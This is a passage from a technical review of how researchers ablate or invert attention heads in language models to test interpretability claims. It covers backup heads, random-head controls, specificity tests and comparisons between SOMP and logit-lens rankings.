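The newer studies suggest that normalisation plays a small part, at least in the tasks they examined. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation.

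### Do backup components switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that does nothing until another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components are active all along and simply respond in proportion to the signal they receive. They adjusted an important neuron's signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of a later component at each dose $\lambda$. The results roughly followed a straight line:

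$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma \lambda$$

Here $b$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the neuron, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the response. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component works against the neuron in the intact model, and its contribution rises as the neuron's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. In Gemma-2-9B, the contribution of one such neuron rose from −2.1 in the intact model to 3.9 at a sufficiently strong dose, so it went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it without any separate switch.

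Of 81 components that the important neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

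This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but weaker evidence for one universal mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit the intermediate doses as well as a line. The line also holds only between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. The researchers chose these 81 components because the components' output weights pointed towards words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

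The account is compatible with the rise in the backup heads' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, because a head can contribute positively overall while part of its output works against the name movers. Together, these heads already supported the correct name before the ablation, since their contribution started above zero.

### Finding and blocking the repair

One can estimate a head's effect without compensation from later heads by running the model normally, saving the later heads' outputs, and holding them at those values during the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backup heads after disabling the name movers. Holding them fixed increased the total drop in logit difference from 0.28 to 0.85. The drop was still limited, so other parts of the model probably also compensated.

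*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses a more limited version. It saves the attention weights from a normal run and reuses them while a head is disabled, so later heads cannot change where they attend but can still read different values. The results were similar with and without this restriction, so changes in attention had little effect on the behaviour the paper examined.

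Holding the backups fixed requires knowing which heads they are. Gong and colleagues look for heads that become more important after the first group $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ disabled}) - E(u \mid S \text{ active})$$

Here $E$ measures how much disabling head $u$ changes the model's whole output distribution. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. In the name task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. When the researchers disabled other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the 94.1% figure fell to about 40%, so the method did not simply find heads that respond to any disruption.

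Direct logit attribution can also find these backups. Gong and colleagues compared each head's direct contribution before and after removing the name movers, and this change ranked a backup above a non-backup head 97.1% of the time. This method requires a known pair of candidate answers, whereas their own score does not. Researchers who already rank heads by projection can look for compensation with little extra work by repeating the ranking after the ablation.

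The growth score was much less informative beyond this well-known circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, it agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. It can help in choosing which heads to examine, but a high score alone does not show that a head compensates for another.

Self-repair can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M one after another. As more heads were disabled, the backup response grew and the copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer less and less. By the tenth head, almost all of that suppression had gone, so reducing it further could offset little more of the damage. Performance may therefore stay flat as the first heads are disabled and then fall steeply, even if all the heads make similar direct contributions.

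### One head at a time or all together

Disabling heads one at a time takes one evaluation per head and shows which heads the model cannot do without, but it can miss heads that substitute for each other. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a head's importance then depends on which other heads are still working. The hypothetical cases below show how different arrangements of heads can produce the same total damage.

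| Arrangement | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The task needs both heads | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The heads work independently | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Testing A and B only as a pair would give 3 in every case. Testing them only one at a time would make both look unimportant in the first case and would count the same damage twice in the second. The name movers and their backups resemble the first case, since removing them together did more damage than the total from removing them separately.

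*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found both patterns for induction heads. Disabling a model's five strongest removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repeated text. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, where many other heads must have been able to do the same job. In four models where the five heads mattered, separately disabling them and the other heads in a larger connected group caused losses that added up to well over the loss from disabling the whole group at once. This resembles the second pattern, but it could also arise because the loss is measured as a percentage of the gain, which leaves little room for effects to add up once most of the gain has gone.

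Disabling a larger group of heads does more damage but makes it harder to tell where the behaviour is located. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the whole connected group eliminated 97.1% of the gain, but that group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Disabling more heads also moves the model further from normal operation, especially if their outputs are replaced with zeros.

Whether to disable heads separately or together should depend on the claim being tested. Testing a claim about one head's role requires disabling that head by itself, and preferably also with its likely backups held fixed or disabled. If the claim is that a ranking has found a group responsible for a behaviour, the whole group must be disabled, and the test repeated for several group sizes. The 0.412 in Huang's study is an average over five separate ablations, so it does not show how the model would perform without all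 five heads. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, since a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs.

Restoring heads to a disabled group one at a time helps connect the two kinds of test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of heads whose removal made a classifier assign a model's stories to a chosen category. In all 50 groups of two or more heads, no single head was enough, partly because the search added heads only when none was sufficient alone, so the restoration test is more informative. Across all 54 groups, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 questions correctly with the heads disabled and 8 with all of them restored. Restoring only the most helpful of the heads tested gave a median of 5.5, so one head rarely accounted for most of the damage.

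## Random heads and other controls

Disabling any 30 heads might lower a model's accuracy, so researchers compare the effect of disabling the 30 highest-ranked heads with that of disabling random groups of the same size. If disabling the highest-ranked heads lowers accuracy far more than disabling almost any random group, the number of disabled heads cannot explain the result.

### Where the random heads come from

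The simplest control, used by Gema and colleagues, draws heads uniformly from the whole model. It tests whether a ranking is better than a random choice. Basile and colleagues instead use layer-matched random heads. They draw as many heads from each layer as the selected set has there, excluding the selected heads. This control tests whether the ranking picks the right heads within each layer.

A control that includes any of the selected heads measures part of the effect it is meant to be compared with. This overlap is rare when heads are drawn from a whole large model but common when they are drawn from a single layer. Three of the five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small are in the first layer, which has 12 heads, so three heads drawn at random from that layer would include at least one selected head 62% of the time. Huang's layer-matched control excludes the selected heads. It also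 draws each layer's replacements together, because separate draws could pick the same head twice and leave the control with fewer heads than the selected set.

### Why the layers matter

Projection rankings often favour late layers, where little computation remains between a head's output and the logits. Gema and colleagues grouped the heads that share key and value vectors and listed the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. In Qwen3-8B, all ten were in layers 29 to 34 of 36. A uniform random sample of 50 heads would include only about eight from those six layers.

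If disabling ten typical late heads lowers a model's accuracy by 12 percentage points and disabling ten typical early heads lowers it by 2, then disabling ten heads chosen uniformly at random would lower it by about 7. A method that picked any ten late heads would beat this control and so appear to have found important heads, even though it had only picked from a more sensitive part of the model.

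Inverting other heads in the same layers can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Basile and colleagues inverted 32 layer-matched random heads, median accuracy at recognising traffic signs across ten random groups fell to 41% of its normal level in Gemma-3-12B and 38% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Inverting the selected heads reduced accuracy to zero in both models, so the selection mattered, but inverting random heads was enough to cause more than half of that loss.

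Disabling random heads can also lower accuracy more than disabling the selected ones. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. They ranked heads in several ways, including by how much their attention favoured the element that appears only once. Disabling the top 800 of these "novelty" heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 16% of the total, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Disabling 800 random heads lowered the median accuracy below 50%.

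The result does not mean that novelty heads interfere with the task. A random group of 800 will almost certainly include some heads the task needs, and the novelty ranking may place those heads near the bottom. Novelty heads may also tend to be in less sensitive layers. The random groups had the same number of heads as the novelty group but were not matched by layer, and Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls would help separate the two explanations.

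The same uncertainty affects *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which compared two groups of heads in Gemma-4-12B. "Content-sensitive" heads responded to changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, while "abstraction-sensitive" heads responded to changes that should, such as replacing "North" with "South". Disabling content-sensitive heads reduced the similarity between the model's pattern of errors and people's more than disabling random heads did. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than disabling random ones. However, the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, and the random heads could be any outside the selected group, so depth may explain part of the difference.

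If a ranking is right to favour certain layers, comparing it with a layer-matched control leaves out that part of its success, which is a reason to report a uniform control as well. The unselected heads in a layer may also include backups or other heads that do the same job, and disabling them makes the ranking look less successful. When the selected set takes up most of a layer, there may not be enough heads left to match it. Pinier and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tried to match 130 heads using only novelty heads, and for 103 of them they had to use a head from a nearby layer.

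### How many random groups

Recent studies differ widely in how many random groups of heads they use. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, relies mainly on a single layer-matched group but recommends at least five when the random group has a large effect.

| Study | Random groups | Matched by layer | Selected heads excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Usually 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Pinier and colleagues, main test | 5 | No | No |
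| Studdiford and Lupyan | 5 for each group size | No | Yes |
| Basile and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Huang, uniform control | 1,000 | No | No |
| Huang, layer-matched control | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

With enough groups, one can estimate how often a random choice would do as much damage as the selected heads. If $m$ of $B$ random groups have an effect at least as large, the Monte Carlo p-value is

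$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

Adding one to both numbers counts the selected group as one of the possible draws, so the p-value is never zero. The smallest possible p-value is 0.17 with five random groups and 0.09 with ten. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 random groups.

Ten random groups can still be convincing when the gap is very large. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inverting 32 selected heads reduced accuracy at reading handwritten digits to zero, while the median for random heads was 100% of normal. But ten groups are too few to estimate reliably how often inverting random heads does serious damage. For traffic signs in Gemma-3-12B, the middle half of the random results ran from 14% to 55% of normal accuracy, a range too wide for a single random group to be a reliable control.

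Testing many random groups normally takes a lot of computation because each group needs a separate evaluation. Huang avoided this by ablating each of the 144 heads separately, then averaging the recorded effects for each random group of five. Like the average for the selected heads, these averages do not measure the effect of ablating all five heads together.

### Huang's held-out test

Huang chose the five heads with the largest ablation effects on the discovery set, then measured how much disabling each one lowered the log-probability of the correct word on 100 held-out prompts. The table gives the average effects in nats (natural-log units).

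| Heads | Average fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval over prompts) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of groups) |
| Layer-matched random heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of groups) |

None of the 1,000 groups in either control had an effect as large as 0.412, so for each control

$$p = \frac{0+1}{1000+1} \approx 0.001$$

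This is the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give.

The layer-matched average is higher than the uniform one, and the real difference is larger because the uniform control can include the selected heads. If 0.029 is close to the average over all 144 heads, the 139 unselected heads have an average effect of only about 0.015. Ablating an unselected head in the same layers as the selected ones therefore does more than three times as much damage as ablating a typical unselected head. Comparing the selected heads only with the whole model would overstate how unusual they are for their layers, though the gap between them and the layer-matched heads is still very large.

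In DistilGPT2, the selected heads had an average effect of 0.586, again larger than in any random group. The uniform control averaged 0.080 and the layer-matched control 0.054. This model has only 72 heads, so the five selected heads have more influence on the uniform average, and the pattern seems reversed. Without them, the uniform average would be about 0.042.

Huang selected these heads because ablating them did the most damage, not by projection. The test therefore checked whether the heads that did the most damage on 100 prompts would also do the most on 100 similar prompts. The ranking was so stable between the two halves that success was almost certain. The same comparison would be a harder test of a projection ranking, because a head's direct score and its ablation effect are different quantities. A projection ranking might also have missed the three heads in the first layer, whose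 outputs can affect the answer through 11 later layers.

### Disabling every head in the chosen layers

In addition to the random control, Xu disables every head in the layers that contain the selected ones, to estimate the most damage that any choice of heads from those layers could be expected to do. One test used a model with 51 million parameters, trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Xu had selected four heads in its first layer because their outputs became much more varied as the model learned the task.

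| Heads disabled in the first layer | Recall accuracy | Prediction error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| Four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

The four selected heads account for 97% of the damage that disabling the whole layer does to recall. The last column adds evidence that their role is specific. Disabling the four selected heads raised the error on ordinary text about as much as disabling the four others, but only disabling the selected heads affected recall.

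The result was less clear in a model with 124 million parameters. Disabling six selected heads lowered accuracy on a copying task from 16.1% to 0.85%, and disabling every head in the same layers lowered it to zero. But disabling a matched random group also lowered it, to 10.6%. Xu describes the selected heads' effect as about four times that of the control, although the reported falls of 15.3 and 5.5 percentage points give a ratio of 2.8. Disabling the random group removed about a third of the model's accuracy, so Xu's own advice to use at least five groups should apply here. Disabling the selected heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points for each of three heads, and by at most one point for each of the other three.

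### The circularity objection

Ablating the top-ranked heads can beat a random control without showing more than the projection scores already do. A head's direct score is the amount it adds to the answer's logit, so removing the highest-scoring heads must lower that logit unless other parts of the model compensate. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 5 above its closest rival's, and the selected heads contribute 6 to that difference. Subtracting their contribution puts the correct answer 1 below the rival. The ablation would change the model's answer and easily beat a random control, but a researcher could have predicted this from the scores alone. Held-out prompts from the same task don't solve the problem, because the heads will probably raise the correct answers' logits there too.

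Gema and colleagues reply that if the damage were merely mechanical, disabling other heads that contribute heavily to the answer's logit should do just as much damage, wherever those contributions come from. But when they disabled the 50 heads with the most negative contrast scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the passage, it did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

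This reply depends on the negative-scoring heads contributing as much to the answer as the selected heads do, and the contrast score does not guarantee that. In the earlier "Yuki" example, the passage had 12 tokens and the rest of the text had 2,988, so the score divided the contribution from the rest by 249. Two very different heads could then have the same negative score:

| Invented head | From the passage | From the rest | Contrast score | Total contribution |
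|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer from elsewhere | 0 | 498 | −2 | 498 |
| Opposes the answer from the passage | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The head in the first row must make an enormous contribution to get a score of −2, while the head in the second row can get that score with only a small push against the answer. Disabling the second head would slightly raise the answer's logit. If many of the 50 heads are like this, the mechanical explanation also predicts that disabling them will do no harm. Gema and colleagues state that these heads make large contributions, but the score distribution they cite shows only that all 50 scores are negative.

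A stricter control would match heads by their total direct contribution and set their outputs to zero, since replacing queries can leave support from the wider text in place. Another control would subtract the selected heads' outputs from the final state while leaving every later layer's output unchanged. This gives the damage that the scores imply, so any difference from the full ablation must come from effects on later layers.

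Other results from the same study answer the circularity objection better. Ablating the selected heads also hurt performance on two long-text benchmarks that were not used to score the heads. Their scores on the original questions did not guarantee this, because the benchmarks have different texts and answers. In two of the six models, ablating heads selected by their attention to the passage did similar damage, although that selection did not use the answer's unembedding direction. The objection is therefore weaker against a loss of performance on other tasks than against a drop in the same answers' logits on the same kind of prompt.

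### Testing unrelated tasks

Ablating selected heads can do more damage than ablating random heads because the selected heads matter for almost everything the model does. A specificity test therefore also measures the effect of ablation on tasks that should not need those heads. Huang subtracted the average effect of ablation on two-number addition from its average effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five selected heads, against an average of 0.011 for random groups (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the test with 500 examples per task instead of 200, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The difference for the selected heads fell to 0.056 nats, and the p-value rose to 0.274. Ablating the selected heads still damaged copying more than either control did, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was weaker.

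In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 with a p-value of 0.001. However, addition is a poor comparison task for such small models. GPT-2 small never gives the right answer and typically assigns it a probability of only about 0.06%. Disabling one of the five heads in the original run lowered the right answer's log-probability by about 0.27 nats on average, but this cannot show that the heads help with addition, since the model cannot add. A better test would use a task that the model can do and that is about as hard as copying.

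Gema and colleagues used three tasks: naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 popular factual questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. They combined the results into a dissociation score for each number of disabled heads $k$:

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval score, $P$ is the mean accuracy on the three other tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the values before ablation. Disabling the top five heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the retrieval score by 20%. If accuracy on the other tasks had fallen from 0.80 to 0.76, a loss of 5%, the dissociation score would be 0.15. A score of 1 means that the model has lost all retrieval ability but no accuracy on the other tasks. Ablating the heads selected by LOCOS produced the highest peak dissociation score in all six models, and accuracy on the other tasks stayed near its normal level.

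The score doesn't show how much ablation damages each task. It is 0.5 when retrieval falls by half and the other tasks are unharmed, but also when retrieval fails completely and the other tasks lose half their accuracy. Averaging the three tasks can hide severe damage to one of them. Comparing each method at its peak score also means comparing different numbers of ablated heads.

A more serious problem is that the three other tasks use short questions, while the retrieval prompts have thousands of tokens. Gema and colleagues' ablation makes a head spread its attention roughly evenly, so each token would receive a weight of about 0.1 in a ten-token question but only about 0.0003 in a 3,000-token prompt. The ablation may therefore harm a short task less, even if that task uses the same heads. Placing the arithmetic questions inside long, irrelevant texts would make the comparison fairer.

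Testing a model on related tasks after ablating a group of heads can show how broad the group's role is. Gema and colleagues selected heads for questions whose answers the model could not copy directly, yet disabling them also harmed literal copying from long texts in five of the six models. The drop was smaller than on the original questions, so these heads seem to support retrieval in general but matter more when the model has to interpret the passage.

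One can also disable heads selected for another concept, which is a harder comparison than disabling random heads because these heads are specialised too. Basile and colleagues tried this on image datasets and found that disabling heads chosen for one dataset did more damage to performance on similar datasets. Disabling heads selected for reading digits also harmed traffic-sign recognition, which they suggest is because many signs contain numbers.

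When an intervention is meant to change part of a model's output without breaking the model, researchers also need to check the rest. Inverting 16 heads selected for colour words removed 82% of those words from LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image captions and lowered a measure of the captions' similarity to human-written ones by 9%. Some of that drop may come from the missing colour words, since the human captions can include them.

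When disabling heads does no damage, researchers need a different control, because the task might be too easy or the measure too insensitive to show an effect. Pinier and colleagues found that disabling novelty heads did less damage than disabling the median random group on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, the damage was within the random range. They also ranked heads separately for each task by their estimated effect on the correct answer, and disabling the highest-ranked heads caused sharp losses. The tasks were therefore sensitive enough to detect important heads, but the novelty ranking had missed them.

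### From correlation to mechanism

Huang sorts claims about heads into five ordered levels. The table applies these levels to a hypothetical group of heads that may supply country names.

| Level | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The heads' outputs vary with whether the answer is a country | Measurements from normal runs |
| Decodability | The outputs contain information about the country | A method that can read the country from them |
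| Intervention effect | Disabling the heads harms answers more than disabling comparable heads | Ablation on held-out data with matched controls |
| Specific causal contribution | The harm is greater for country questions than for other tasks | A specificity test with its own random baseline |
| Mechanistic role | The heads find the relevant place and write the name of its country | Tests of what the heads read, what they write and how later parts use it |

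Huang places the GPT-2 result at the third level because its specificity test did not hold up in the larger run. Reaching the fifth level would require evidence from further experiments, such as swapping activations between prompts, studying how the heads respond to different inputs, or changing their outputs along a single direction.

A projection score does not fit neatly into the ladder, because it decodes a head's output but also measures a direct contribution to the logit, which an ordinary decoder does not. A head can also reach the higher levels without passing the lower ones, as the heads that mark positions for induction heads do.

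Pinier and colleagues found evidence against a plausible mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. Heads that attended to repeated elements also tended to represent the abstract pattern, and they were in similar layers to the heads that represented it most strongly. This suggested that the repetition heads helped build that representation. Disabling 130 of them lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads' outputs on every trial.

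The researchers also compared the repetition heads with random groups of heads, chosen so that disabling either would do roughly the same overall damage. Each random group needed only 25 heads to do this. Disabling the random groups slightly lowered a measure of how consistently later heads represented the pattern across question formats, while disabling the repetition heads raised it from 0.401 to 0.427. The repetition heads contributed to the task, but the later heads did not need them to represent the pattern.

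## Logit lens, sparse selection and random heads compared

A ranking that beats random heads may still be no better than a simpler ranking. Basile and colleagues compared SOMP with both by inverting heads chosen in three ways. The first group had the highest explained shares under SOMP, which measure how much of a head's output a list of concept words can reproduce. The second had the highest mean logits for the same words, a simple extension of the logit lens. The third was random, with as many heads in each layer as the SOMP group. The random results below are medians over ten such groups.

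### Country questions and toxic text

In Mistral-7B, the target was country names, which answer just over 6% of the test questions in TriviaQA. Basile and colleagues scored the model's answers by F1, which measures word overlap and so gives credit for partly correct answers. Inverting SOMP heads lowered F1 most on country questions, whereas inverting logit-lens heads lowered it about equally on country questions and the rest. Inverting random heads had no significant effect.

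The logit-lens heads therefore matter for trivia questions in general, not specifically for those about countries. Ablating even a perfectly chosen set of country heads would probably hurt performance on the other questions somewhat, since a question about a river or a king can also depend on knowing the country.

The toxicity tests used two sets of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) contains text from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) contains prompts written to provoke harmful replies. On TET, inverting 32 SOMP heads reduced the number of toxic replies, as counted by a classifier, to 0.49 times the normal number, compared with 0.68 for logit-lens heads and 0.95 for random heads. The corresponding figures on RTP were 0.66, 0.71 and 1.13. Inverting random heads tended to increase the number of toxic replies on RTP, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the reduction.

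Basile and colleagues also counted offensive words that they had not used to select heads. With eight SOMP heads inverted on RTP, the classifier found 17% fewer toxic replies, but these words were as frequent as before. With 32 heads inverted, their frequency fell by 28%. Neither measure shows whether the replies still made sense, and a model that produces nonsense may also produce fewer insults.

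### Classifying and describing images

The image tests used LLaVA-NeXT-7B. In one set, the model chose a class name for each image in six datasets. In the other, it wrote captions for photographs, and Basile and colleagues counted the words for colours, sentiments or quantities. The table gives selected results as a fraction of the value without intervention, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

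| Measure | Heads inverted | SOMP | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Toxic replies, TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 32 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy, traffic signs (GTSRB) | 8 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy, textures (DTD) | 8 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
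| Accuracy, textures (DTD) | 32 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Colour words in captions | 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Colour words in captions | 32 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment words in captions | 8 | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.10 |

SOMP's advantage is clearest in the captions. Inverting eight heads chosen by SOMP removed 73% of the colour words, while inverting eight chosen by the logit lens removed none. In both cases, the captions remained about as similar to human-written ones as before, at 0.96 and 0.97 of the normal score. For sentiment words, the logit-lens heads did no better than random ones.

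Basile and colleagues also multiplied the selected heads' outputs by five. With eight SOMP heads amplified, the captions contained about four times as many sentiment words as before, compared with 1.10 times for logit-lens heads and no change for random ones. With 32 logit-lens heads amplified, sentiment words fell to 0.87 times their original number and the similarity score fell to 0.58. In the same test for quantity words, the word count fell to 0.33 times the original and the similarity score to 0.54. The logit-lens heads clearly affect the captions, but amplifying 32 of them damages the text without adding the target words.

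The intervention can also change more than the listed words. When the researchers inverted 16 quantity heads, the caption "Two women walking dogs on leashes" became "Woman walking dog on leash", which lost the plurals as well as the number. Amplifying the same heads produced "Three people walking two dogs on leashes", which has more quantity words but the wrong number of people.

### How large the advantage is

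In image classification, ablating the heads chosen by SOMP hurt performance more than ablating those chosen by the logit lens in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset and number of heads. The averages below, taken over the six datasets, better show the size of the difference.

| Heads inverted | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Average damage was slightly greater with 16 logit-lens heads than with eight SOMP heads, and slightly greater with 32 logit-lens heads than with 16 SOMP heads. Switching from the logit lens to SOMP therefore increased the damage a little less than doubling the number of logit-lens heads did. The toxicity results are similar. Inverting 32 logit-lens heads reduced toxic replies on TET to 0.68 of normal, the same as inverting 16 SOMP heads.

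Even inverting 32 logit-lens heads removed fewer colour words from the captions than inverting eight SOMP heads, and it did not change the number of sentiment words. One likely reason is that any serious damage to the model can lower its classification accuracy, so a generally important head counts as a success on that measure, whereas the number of colour words in an otherwise normal caption falls only if the heads have something to do with colour. The logit lens also found generally important heads for the country questions, which supports this explanation.

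### Near-ties, weak effects and damaging random heads

The logit lens did better in one classification test, textures with eight heads, but neither method had a meaningful effect there. SOMP led by less than 0.05 in four other tests: house numbers with 16 heads, and handwritten digits (MNIST), satellite scenes and traffic signs with 32 heads. Some of these gaps may be small because the scores were already near chance. Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so scores of 0.12 and 0.14 on MNIST leave little room for a difference.

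On TET with eight heads, the logit lens led SOMP, 0.81 to 0.83. Basile and colleagues report the spread of the random results but no uncertainty for the other two methods, so it is unclear whether this 0.02 difference, or SOMP's smallest leads, would hold on another sample of prompts.

Eight SOMP heads were sometimes too few. In the larger LLaVA-NeXT-13B, inverting eight left accuracy at 0.97 on handwritten digits, 1.00 on house numbers and 0.91 on traffic signs. Inverting 32 lowered these to 0.00, 0.06 and 0.06. The larger model has more heads, so eight are a smaller share of the total, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because eight heads were enough to remove 77% of the colour words from the same model's captions.

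The comparison with random heads is clearest for the smallest group of heads that produces the effect. Inverting 32 heads could be too many in models with fewer heads. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inverting 32 random heads also damaged traffic-sign recognition. Inverting 16 SOMP heads reduced accuracy to 0.07 and 0.00 in these models, while inverting 16 random heads left it at 0.91 and 0.92.

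One caption result shows why word counts need to be read with a measure of caption quality. In Gemma-3-12B, inverting 32 random heads reduced colour words to 0.27 of normal, while inverting 32 SOMP heads left them at 1.06. But the similarity score fell to 0.25 with the random heads, compared with 0.68 with the SOMP heads, so the random heads probably removed colour words because the captions had largely broken down. Inverting the 32 SOMP heads also failed, since it damaged the captions without removing the colours. Inverting eight SOMP heads worked much better, leaving 0.33 of the colour words with a similarity score of 0.97.

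Basile and colleagues also leave some failures out of their published caption results for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reporting only settings in which the similarity score stayed above 0.5 with SOMP heads. This excludes 4 of the 18 combinations of model, concept and number of heads, so the published results overstate how reliably SOMP works in these two models.

### What the comparison does not separate

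Basile and colleagues present SOMP's use of many prompts as an advantage over the logit lens, which is normally applied to one vector at a time. Their intervention results do not test this advantage, because the logit-lens baseline also averaged its scores over prompts, so the results compare two ways of summarising the same prompts.

The summaries differ in at least two respects. The mean logit uses a single direction, the average of the concept words' directions, while SOMP can use up to 50 directions with separate coefficients. The mean logit also grows with the size of a head's output, unless the method normalises each head separately, while the explained share divides by that size. Combining these choices gives four possible scores, which the table applies to heads A and B from the earlier example. A's output is small but relates only to countries, while B's has a larger country component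 but relates mostly to something else.

| Directions | Size of the country part | Share of the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the country words | A 0.5, B 1.0 | A 50%, B 5% |
| All the country words | A 2, B 8 | A 100%, B 10% |

The top-left entries are mean logits and the bottom-left ones are squared lengths, so only the order of the two heads is comparable between rows. B ranks first by size and A ranks first by share in both rows, so in this example dividing by the head's output changes the ranking and using extra directions does not. The extra directions would matter for a head that raises some countries' logits and lowers others, because its mean country logit can be zero. Basile and colleagues compared only the top-left and bottom-right scores, so either the division or the extra directions could explain their results.

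It is also uncertain whether the baseline belongs in the top-left cell. In the later *LocUS* paper, the same group (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes the original SOMP scoring as first passing each head's output through the model's final normalisation. The original formulas don't include this step. If the logit-lens baseline included it, its scores already ignored most of the difference in size between heads, and SOMP's advantage would have to come from something else, such as the extra directions.

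The explained share also ignores the sign, unlike the mean logit, so SOMP can rank a suppressing head highly. Inverting such a head promotes the concept, which should have put SOMP at a disadvantage. Its success on captions suggests that few of its top heads were suppressing heads, or that their effect was small.

The random groups were drawn from the same layers as the SOMP heads, but not the same layers as the logit-lens heads. If the logit lens selected heads from more sensitive layers, ablating random heads from those layers might have done similar damage. A separate random control for each method would show how much of each result comes from the choice of layers.

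Basile and colleagues included the logit lens only in the tests on Mistral-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B. LLaVA-NeXT-7B is a version of Mistral-7B with image input added, so the comparison between SOMP and the logit lens depends on one underlying language model. SOMP usually beats random heads in the tests on Gemma, Qwen and the larger LLaVA, but these tests don't show whether it beats the logit lens.

### Later work with the same ranking

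No independent replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026. Maiorca, who co-authored the original work, presents it again in a thesis.

*LocUS* comes closer to providing new evidence, because it uses the SOMP ranking for another purpose and in other models. Tallini and colleagues tried to change the toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy of a model's text by adding a vector to its internal activations. They computed the vector from the difference between examples with and without the property. They kept only the heads whose explained share was more than two standard deviations above the average, and restricted the vector to directions associated with words for the property. The threshold selected 41 or 42 of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B.

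The explained shares were low. For sentiment in film reviews, the highest-ranked head in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a share of 11%. Its main words were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which describe the subject of the reviews rather than their sentiment. These words were on the list because Tallini and colleagues had derived it automatically from the reviews. The second head (9%) had more plausible words, including "terrible", "great" and "wonderful".

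In Mistral-7B, the method lowered the toxicity score from 0.237 to 0.020, compared with 0.102 for a method that selects heads by training a small classifier on each one. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at about 0.62. The sycophancy score fell from 57.0 to 14.9 in the DeepSeek model but rose from 80.9 to 83.8 in Llama-8B.

However, the head ranking may not account for most of the reduction in toxicity. A version of the method that steered every layer, with no selection of heads, lowered toxicity in Mistral-7B to 0.010. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, was 7.2 without steering, 8.2 with the full method and 10.1 with the version that steered every layer. Selecting heads may therefore do more to limit disruption to the text than to reduce toxicity. The main comparisons are with other steering methods, so they do not show how well logit-lens heads or random heads would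 do at the same strength.

### What a factorial test can reveal

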